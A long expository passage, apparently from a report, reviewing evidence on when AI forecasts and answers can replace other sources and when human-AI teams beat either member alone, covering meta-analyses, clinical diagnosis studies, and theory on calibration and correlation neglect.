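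ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price for each question taken from a prediction platform. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due and found that 442 did significantly worse. None was reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. This comparison puts the forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because the price they saw was ten days older. But three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than they would have by copying that older price.

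Without the price, the institute's own test models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. Adding the price as a second source improved their scores greatly, but the models used it badly, since submitting the price unchanged would have scored higher still.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a live contest between a team of ten AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. Because nobody knows the outcomes when the teams forecast, leaked answers can't distort the result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means the teams did equally well.

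| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons was small enough to be due to chance. Metaculus reports that in the spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but that many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. The two teams therefore went wrong on partly different questions, and a mixed team might have beaten both, though Metaculus compared only the separate teams. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. A team of all 274 AI systems in the summer contest scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

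In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) judges that AI forecasters are now as good as the best humans on ordinary questions. He is less sure about conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at these.

Alexander also gives an example in which a second source would not have helped. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. Both groups had underestimated AI, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

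### How often people still open other sources

Many people now read an AI answer without opening another source. Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
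| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not account for the whole difference. They appeared more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks a question may need only one fact. The researchers identified which searches produced a summary by repeating them in April, so some people may have seen a different page. Most people clicked nothing even without a summary. The 1% matters more for checking, because people almost never opened the sources a summary cited.

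Wikipedia's loss is smaller. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down about 8% from the same months of 2024 and attributed the fall to AI. Bots, including those that collect text for AI systems, made more than 88 billion page views in 2025.

The number of new questions posted each month on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has fallen by more than 99% from its peak. Programmers posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the busiest month. They posted 3,862 in December 2025, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

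AI did not start this decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates its start to about June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and attributes it partly to moderators closing beginners' questions. The figures also count only new questions, and programmers can still read millions of old answers.

At first, people seem to have given AI the routine questions and kept the unusual ones for other people. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. The whole site received fewer questions than that in July 2026, so programmers must since have taken most of their unusual questions elsewhere too.

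### Reasons to keep other sources

Another source may have information the AI never sees. In one question from Tao and colleagues, forecasters had to estimate an album's first-week sales. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, but traders were 99% sure that sales would pass 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. An AI judge examined the forecasts that did worst relative to the market and attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. A more intelligent model would not have helped much with the album, because the useful evidence was in sales data rather than in the pages it could search.

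A named source also lets people trace a claim. The click figures show that few readers follow a citation, but one who does can expose an error to everyone else, as happened to Deloitte.

AI systems also depend on these sources. When Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live markets, it scored 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). The second score is much worse than always saying 50%. In tests by Tao and colleagues, changing the search service altered one model's score by as much as 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference among the four models in the main comparison. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the links in the AI summaries that Pew Research Center examined.

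If people stop visiting such sites, they may stop writing for them. The Wikimedia Foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. AI answers could then get worse, especially about new software and recent events, which older text can't cover. This is still a prediction. AI models became much better at programming in the same years that people left Stack Overflow, so any harm has been smaller than the gains from elsewhere. A person can reasonably stop visiting Wikipedia without doing it noticeable damage, but millions of people doing so could harm it.

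If an AI summary takes a date from Wikipedia and the reader then finds the same date on Wikipedia, the match shows only that the AI copied it correctly. A reader who treats the match as independent confirmation is making an error called correlation neglect.

### Reasons to drop some of them

Other sources also contain errors, and they can be slow and expensive. Court filings had defective citations even before lawyers had chatbots. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system will answer almost any question immediately.

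AI may also be more accurate than the source it replaces. On 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower scores are better, the system that Alur and colleagues tested scored 0.108, members of the public scored 0.145, and superforecasters scored 0.111, which is too close to the AI's score to tell them apart. Switching to the AI would therefore have improved accuracy for someone who relied on the public's forecasts, but reduced it for someone who relied on prices from heavily traded markets.

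In medicine, GPT-4 working alone from a doctor's written summary outscored doctors who had their usual reference works and search engines. But members of the public, who had to describe the symptoms themselves, did better with their normal sources than with a chatbot. An AI's accuracy on well-written questions is therefore not enough to decide whether a particular person should stop using a health website.

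None of these comparisons shows whether a current AI model is more accurate than Wikipedia, a textbook or a programming forum. A reference work may be excellent on settled facts but months out of date on recent ones. An AI model with search may find newer information but repeat an early news report that later turned out to be wrong.

### When dropping a source is premature

Dropping a source is premature until someone has compared its errors with the AI's on the questions the person actually asks. A benchmark average can't replace this comparison, because a model's accuracy can vary by topic. The models that Tao and colleagues tested came within 0.004 of the market on ordinary sports bets, and almost all of their shortfall came from other questions, such as album sales and awards, so a sports fan and a record company would reach different conclusions about the same model.

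A simple comparison can show what a second source adds. Suppose an accountant puts 100 ordinary tax questions to both an AI model and a reference book. They give different answers to 12, and the accountant settles those by reading the statute. The AI is right on 8, the book on 3 and neither on 1, so the book corrects the AI on 3 questions in 100. If each look-up takes three minutes, checking every answer takes five hours, or 100 minutes for each of those errors. That time is well spent if a mistake could lead to a large fine, but hard to justify if the client only wants a rough estimate.

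Eleven useful disagreements are too few to prove that the AI is better. If the AI and the book were equally reliable, a split of 8 to 3 or more uneven would occur more than one time in five. The test also misses questions on which both gave the same wrong answer, which is more likely if the AI learned from the book. The result applies only to that model and that edition, so the accountant should repeat the comparison when either changes.

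## What hundreds of experiments show when pooled

An accountant who compares an AI model with a reference book learns how they perform on one office's questions. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for conditions that change it. Vaccaro and colleagues have published two on human-AI teams, the 2024 review and *AutoAnalysis*. Both found that, on average, teams do better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

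### How Hedges' g works

One experiment counts right answers, another counts minutes and a third grades essays. To pool such results, researchers convert each one to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations:

g = J × (team's average − comparison average) / S.

S is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between participants. J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences.

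Suppose 25 people sort photographs without help and average 70% correct, while another 25 use an AI system and average 75%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the difference is half a standard deviation, and the correction for small samples makes g about 0.49. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 69% of those without it. If scores varied twice as much, the same five-point difference would give a g of about 0.25. Converting a pooled g back into percentage points therefore requires knowing how much participants' scores varied.

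A g of zero means no difference. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of their review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reversed the sign for measures where lower is better, such as time or errors, so that a positive g always favours the team.

### Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023

For the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, mostly with AI systems that classify or predict rather than generate text. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input first and a person made the final decision.

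Compared with people alone, teams had a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is clear augmentation. Compared with the better of the two, the average was negative, but it depended heavily on which of them was stronger:

| Comparisons in the 2024 review | Team against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
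| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing from set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

When the AI was stronger than the people, teams beat people alone by 0.74 and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, so they closed a little more than half of the gap between the two. The kidney doctors who used GPT-5 closed about half.

The overall average of −0.23 is roughly what you would get if the person was stronger than the AI in three comparisons out of ten. If AI systems improve and the person is stronger in only one out of ten, the average will fall to about −0.44, even if people work with AI as well as before. A more negative average in later years would therefore not show that people had become worse at working with AI.

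The result for creative work is less certain than the others, because it rests on 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero. The difference between creating and choosing is still statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing often combines an idea, which the person may supply, with the routine work of filling in details, which AI does well.

The method is also slightly biased against teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the team is then compared with that higher score. This could explain part of a small shortfall, but hardly one of half a standard deviation.

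### Bird photographs and hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of who is stronger by setting the fake hotel reviews against another task from the same experiment:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Malone explains in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That fits both rows, but the original experiment suggests that something else contributed to the success with birds.

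Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers, about 25 for each combination of task and type of help. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves so that 22 of every 30 were right, but told participants that the system was 90% accurate. They put seven of the eight errors into two groups of five difficult cases, such as two similar species of woodpecker. Some participants saw only the AI's answers, while others also saw a note on each difficult case about how often the AI got that kind wrong.

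On the bird photographs, only people who saw the notes did better than both people alone and the AI. Those who saw the AI's answers without the notes did worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI. They could tell the two species apart, but gave up their own judgement when the AI's answer differed. The 90% therefore shows what a stronger person can do when told where the AI is weak, and few real users can count on being told.

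The hotel figure of 69% also appears to come from people who saw the notes, and they could have done much better. Each review was either real or fake, so on reviews with a note that the AI was right only 20% of the time, the best response was to choose the opposite of its answer. Someone who did that on the ten reviews with notes and followed the AI on the other 20 would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. The notes did not improve people's scores on those ten, and helped mainly because people followed the AI more often on the other 20.

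A third task, which MIT Sloan's article leaves out, was sorting satellite images. People alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but the AI's help made no significant difference. They had little room to improve, and they already corrected the AI's errors without notes. So a gain is more likely when the person is better than the AI, but it isn't guaranteed.

### Experiments with generative AI

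The 2024 review contained a hint that teams were improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect. If that trend had continued, later experiments should have shown synergy.

They did not. For *AutoAnalysis*, the AI agents that Vaccaro and colleagues used examined 15,495 records and kept 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. (The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.)

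| Comparison | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The second row for *AutoAnalysis* uses only the 171 results that included a score for AI alone. The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers removed eight unusual experiments out of 54, the newer figure became −0.20. So the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but two nearly separate sets of experiments, with different kinds of AI, both show one.

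The estimated gain over people alone may be a little too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that appears when researchers or journals leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished. Neither meta-analysis found clear signs of this pattern when comparing people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

#### Dividing the work

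Teams in *AutoAnalysis* did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, such as when a person gathered the files and the agent Manus analysed them. This was true whether teams were compared with people alone (p = 0.005) or with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (p = 0.031). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if dividing the task had no effect.

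The second of these results is weak evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many conditions and did not adjust for the number of tests. In a dozen independent tests of conditions that have no effect, at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 nearly half the time. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that split easily. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the question. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

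*AutoAnalysis* found that explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the 2024 review did not. An explanation can raise people's scores by persuading them to accept more of the AI's answers, most of which may be right. That would bring the team's score closer to the AI's, but not above it.

### Feedback on earlier answers

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They recorded how each experiment in the 2024 review's 74 papers was set up. Participants typically completed 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback.

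| Conditions in the 2024 review | Comparisons | Team against the better of the two (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Any without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it does not establish synergy. The clearest result is the loss when people got explanations without feedback. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is. Otherwise, people may find a fluent reason for a wrong answer as convincing as a reason for a right one.

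These findings are correlational because none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or recruit more motivated people. When Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adding each of the original review's other conditions in turn, the direction of the results did not change, but unrecorded differences could still explain them.

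Averaging over a whole session could hide some of the benefit, since people who learn during the session do better at the end than at the beginning. In the three studies with data on individual cases, participants came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information to learn from. This raises a team's score towards the AI's. To beat the AI, people would also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

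The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, announced that the earlier verdict had been "overly pessimistic". That is a fair comment on what teams might achieve with practice, but the reanalysis doesn't change the average for the teams that researchers tested. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs. A doctor who sends a patient home, unlike a weather forecaster, may never learn whether the judgement was right.

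### Two experiments in which teams did better

A person and an AI working together can beat either alone. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested 69 people in a classroom game based on real sales data. In each round, players decided how many units of a product to order without knowing future demand, and deliveries could arrive late or never. They earned money for every sale and paid to store unsold units.

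| Who placed the orders | Profit score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| A language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A language model advised by the formula, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| A person advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

By the researchers' calculation, the team in the last row beat the better of the person and the model by about 10%. They had registered their predictions beforehand, so they could not have picked the favourable comparison afterwards. (The person "alone" had the formula's advice, but so did the model.)

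People noticed things the model missed. The formula counted lost deliveries as stock on its way, and the model sometimes followed it, but players realised the goods were not coming and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand. When the product was a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. But when people could only offer occasional guidance, results were slightly worse than when the model worked alone.

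An average gain doesn't prove that any individual gained. If weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, the team average could beat both the average person and the model, although no player beat their own baseline, meaning the higher of their solo score and the model's. Baek and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of these baselines with the distribution of team scores. If, for example, 70% of baselines were 0.5 or less but only 40% of team scores were, at least 30% of players must have gained from the teamwork. For the three products, this minimum was between 30% and 60%. Each group had only about 20 players, so chance alone would produce some gap, and the lower figures are not very reliable. The average gain per player was clear for only one product.

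Players read the model's reasons and saw sales after every round, the two features that Berger and colleagues recommend. The person and the model were also almost equally good alone. Either these features or the similar ability could help explain the gain, but the experiment varied neither. The researchers' tests without people used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, all lighter versions of their makers' models, and a stronger model might spot lost deliveries by itself.

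Conversation may help too. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People were right 55.5% of the time alone, and GPT-4o 71%. People who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39% alone, yet it still raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. (Riedl and Weidmann count the whole gain over people alone as "synergy". The 16 points with Llama are synergy in the stricter sense too, because people alone were the better of the two. With GPT-4o, only the gain beyond GPT-4o's own score would count.)

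They then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. The contrast suggests that a conversation can lead people to a right answer that neither side had at the start. But the two experiments also used different questions, people and AI systems. The British adults who asked chatbots about symptoms also had conversations, yet they did worse than people without a chatbot at naming a relevant condition.

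### What the averages leave out

*AutoAnalysis* has an up-to-date search, but it covers older AI systems because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, and an experiment can take two years to reach a journal. The British symptom study, for instance, tested people in 2024 and appeared in 2026. The pooled figures are therefore weak evidence of how well people work with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Stronger models will beat people alone on more tasks, and in the 2024 review, teams did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI beat people alone. But newer systems may be better at explaining their answers or asking for missing information, which could help teams.

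Results also varied widely. In both meta-analyses, more than nine-tenths of the variation came from real differences between experiments or the conditions within them, and the rest came from chance differences in who took part. An average of −0.35 could still include large gains in some kinds of work and large losses in others. A hospital choosing a diagnostic program should give more weight to one good trial of a similar program than to either average.

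The average also depends on which tasks researchers choose. About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 review involved choosing from set options, which is a small part of most people's work. Some experiments used as few as 15 images, so their results may not hold for other images. When Riedl and Weidmann accounted for this uncertainty in the older experiment, the teams' advantage over both members held up on two tasks but not on questions from a law school entrance test.

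Pooling also treats all mistakes on a given task as equally serious. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth including even if the team is less accurate on average. For example, a radiologist who adds five false alarms but catches one fatal tumour lowers the accuracy score but may save a life.

Finally, the two meta-analyses can't measure synergy in work that neither a person nor an AI system can do alone, because there are no solo scores to compare with the team's. For example, a shop owner who can't program and an AI system without information about how the shop runs may be able to build a good stock-keeping program together. Teams have the most to gain from this kind of work, but nobody knows how common it is.

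## Why a second judge helps in some cases and harms in others

As the example with Anna and Ben showed, a team beats the AI only if it fixes more of the AI's errors than it adds by overriding correct answers. This gets harder as AI improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to override by mistake.

Suppose the AI alone is right on a share a of the questions. The override rate is the share of its correct answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. The team beats the AI only if

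catch rate × (1 − a) > override rate × a.

When the AI is right 80% of the time, a second judge improves on it only if their catch rate is more than four times their override rate. Anna's catch rate was less than three times her override rate, while Ben's was nine times his. At 95% accuracy, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the override rate, so someone who catches half of the AI's errors must spoil less than about 2.6% of its correct answers. At 99%, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

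### The conditions for synergy

Synergy also requires the team to beat the person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out the exact conditions for yes-or-no questions. If the team always keeps an answer that both members gave, it achieves synergy when both of these are true, and only then:

- When the team sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
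- When the team sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

Anna kept her own answer in 15 disputes and was right in 6, so she fails the condition about siding with the person. Ben kept his in 13 and was right in 9, so he passes. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only this condition needs checking, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

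People sometimes abandon an answer that both they and the AI gave, so the general rule has to count every change. To beat both the AI and the person working alone, the team must correct more of the AI's wrong answers than it spoils of the AI's right ones, and the same must hold for the person's answers.

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven earlier studies of clinicians. In each, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Researchers simulated the AI in five of the studies and used a real system for the spinal X-rays and the colorectal lesions. The published counts give these results:

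| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Catches | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 72 | 102 |
| Possible bleeding, endoscopy | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 414 | 702 |
| Possible bowel inflammation, endoscopy | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 55 | 25 |
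| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions, video | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 1,199 | 424 |

The team did better than either member alone in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least as good as the AI. In the other four, the AI was stronger, and the team's performance fell between the two.

A team can achieve synergy even if its members often reject correct advice. In the colitis study, when only the AI was right, clinicians rejected its answer 345 times and accepted it 174 times. They still beat the AI because they caught so many of its errors.

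### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues suggest that the four teams with a stronger AI failed because of a "dominance trap", in which people who work with a very good AI stop correcting it, so the team loses the benefit of their knowledge.

The counts do not fit this explanation well. In the four failed studies, where the AI was stronger, clinicians kept the right answer on 86% of the 1,188 readings where only they were right at first, compared with 69% in the three successful studies. They did worse than the AI mainly because they also kept their wrong answers more often. On the 2,016 readings where only the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 37% in the successful studies.

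Usually sticking to your own answer also does more harm when the AI is stronger. When only the person or only the AI was right, it was the AI in 63% of cases in the failed studies and 43% in the successful ones. The same habit will therefore hurt in the first group and may help in the second.

The trap may still exist in other settings, because these clinicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably protected their judgement. The breast-screening readers and the raters given Claude Sonnet's candidate answers saw the AI's suggestions from the start, and they caught fewer of its errors than unaided people did. Those experiments show that AI can lead people to correct fewer errors, but they don't show that a stronger AI has a larger effect. To test that, researchers would have to give similar people the same cases with AI systems of different accuracy.

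### Why confidence cannot settle every dispute

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever judge is more confident can fail even when both judges are honest and accurate about their own uncertainty.

Peng and colleagues assume that each judge is *calibrated*, which means that when a doctor gives patients an 80% chance of illness, 80% of them are ill. A fixed rule then turns the two judges' probabilities into a yes or no, for example by averaging them. They showed that every such rule, unless it essentially always follows the same judge, does worse than the less accurate judge on some possible set of cases. So combining two judges with a fixed rule can't guarantee a better result than both achieve alone.

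An invented example, based on the method of their proof, has 22 patients:

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate of illness | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Healthy | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| 8 | Ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | Ill | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 80% | 57% |
| 8 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | Ill | 33% | 100% | 67% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives ten patients an 80% chance of being ill, and eight of them are. The doctor gives three others a 33% chance, and one of them is ill. Alone, the doctor and the AI each misdiagnose three patients. The average of their estimates is above 50% for every patient, so averaging means diagnosing everyone as ill, which is wrong for four patients. Following the more confident judge leads to the same four errors.

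Someone with a record of both judges' past estimates could do much better. They could see that every patient with one estimate of 80% and one of 33% is healthy, and so diagnose all 22 correctly. They couldn't see this from either judge's confidence, because the pattern depends on the combination of the two estimates.

The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain. A hospital could therefore let the AI decide and ask a doctor to overrule it only on obvious mistakes. Even when the doctor is 95% confident, overruling the AI is not guaranteed to be safe, because the doctor may be wrong unusually often in the cases where the AI disagrees.

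This worst-case result proves that a bad set of cases exists for every rule, but not that such cases are common. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. With squared error, which the Brier score for forecasts uses, the average of two judges' estimates never does worse than the worse judge.

Peng and colleagues say the problem can be avoided with judges whose errors are independent, or with data on how the judgements relate to each other and to the truth. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that AI and doctors make different mistakes, and that statistically combining their diagnoses was more accurate than relying on either. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, a method that weights each judgement by its confidence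 can beat both partners even when the AI is stronger. But past data do not always help. One of the rules that Shi and colleagues tested on human and AI judgements learned from earlier questions and gained almost nothing.

### Evidence counted twice

Whether an AI's agreement confirms a person's view depends on where the AI got its evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on one flag alone, the chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%.

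Now suppose the AI uses the same features that the doctor noticed, and always agrees with the doctor. Its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence will think it is 83.1%. This is correlation neglect, one of the two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists who read X-rays with AI.

Correlation neglect can make a person less accurate with AI than without it. Suppose someone measures a quantity, such as a hormone level, with tests that are correct on average. The tests' errors are independent, and each has a variance of 1, meaning that the squared error averages 1.

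1. The person averages tests 1 and 2. The error variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.50.
2. An AI reports a new result, test 3. The average of all three has a variance of 3/9 = 0.33, so the AI helps.
3. Instead, the AI repeats test 2, but the person thinks it is a new result. The person's estimate is (T1 + 2T2)/3, where T1 and T2 are the two results. Its variance is (1 + 4)/9 = 0.56, which is worse than using no AI.

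The harm in step 3 came from giving test 2 twice as much weight as test 1, even though the AI told the person nothing false. A person who recognised the repeat would have ignored it and stayed at 0.50. Amin and colleagues show more generally that the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus a penalty for misusing it, so the advice does harm when the penalty is larger.

#### Distrust as a partial remedy

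A follow-up paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), added a second mistake, giving the AI's evidence too much or too little weight. The two mistakes can offset each other. If the person in step 3 gave the repeated test only a quarter of a normal test's weight, the variance would fall from 0.56 to 0.51. But if they gave a new test only a quarter of its proper weight, the variance would rise from 0.33 to 0.41. Distrusting the AI therefore makes people more accurate when it repeats what they already know, but less accurate when it gives them new information.

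Kong and colleagues estimated both mistakes from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and could change their answer. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. Teams with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Teams with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.5%, about the same as that model alone.

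The larger problem for the GPT-4o team was that people trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they accepted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that accepted it 92% of the time raised the score to 87.7%. Correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent, does not explain the team's shortfall. The AI's evidence overlapped with people's own by only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the extreme case in which people ignored the overlap completely.

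With Llama, the same kind of rule lowered the score by 1.4 points. The rule used only the person's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question, while people could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. So people's judgement was worth keeping with the weaker model but mostly hurt performance with the stronger one.

Riedl and Weidmann got a different result with GPT-4o on questions about the same subjects. People who discussed the questions with the model scored higher than the 71% it scored alone. Kong and colleagues counted only cases in which the AI recommended a definite option, which may explain part of the difference. Whether a team counts as achieving synergy can depend on how researchers treat answers in which the AI recommended no definite option.

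### The cases compared

These theories suggest four things to look for: which member of the pair is stronger, how much their errors or evidence overlap, whether people find out if they were right, and how much effort it takes to check an answer. Few experiments measured the last two, so the entries below are rough judgements about each kind of work.

| Case | Stronger alone | Overlap | Feedback | Cost of checking | Did the team beat both? |
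|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess, 2005–08 | Engine | Partial | After each game | Low for tactics, high for long plans | Probably |
| Inventory game, 2026 | About equal | Partial | After each round | Low | Yes |
| Fact-checking with evidence but no AI verdict, 2025 | AI | Partial | Rare | Low, as the AI finds the evidence | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions on video | Doctors | Large | Later, from the laboratory | Low | Yes |
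| Knee MRI scans | AI | Small | Slow | Moderate | No |
| Chest X-rays | Usually AI | Large (same image) | Rare | Moderate | No |
| Kidney cases with GPT-5 | AI | Unknown | Slow | High | No |
| Judging AI answers, with candidate answers | AI, slightly | Moderate | Rare | Varies | No |

Whether the person or the AI is stronger is the best single guide to whether combining them will help, but it is not a reliable one. The AI was stronger in both chess and fact-checking, and the teams still won. Chess players knew their engines' weaknesses, and the fact-checkers' verdicts counted only where the AI was unsure. Both teams had some way of telling when to prefer the person's answer, and Peng and colleagues showed that a combining rule needs this knowledge.

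How often a doctor and an AI are wrong on the same cases is not enough to predict how well they will do together. On the knee scans, both were wrong at first on 83 of 1,548 readings, close to the 73 expected if their errors were unrelated. Always choosing the better of their two answers would have scored 94.6%, but the team scored 77.3%. On the colorectal videos, both were wrong twice as often as expected from unrelated errors, and always choosing the better answer would have scored 87.0%. The team scored 80.2%, which was better than either the doctor or the AI alone.

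The theory does not explain why one group picked so much better than the other. When only the AI was right, doctors reading knee scans kept their own wrong answer 84% of the time, and doctors watching the colorectal videos did so 23% of the time. The conditions for synergy show that this difference decided the result. It could be due to the doctors, the diseases or the AI systems, which all differed between the studies. The models also leave out conversations that lead to an answer neither member had at the start.

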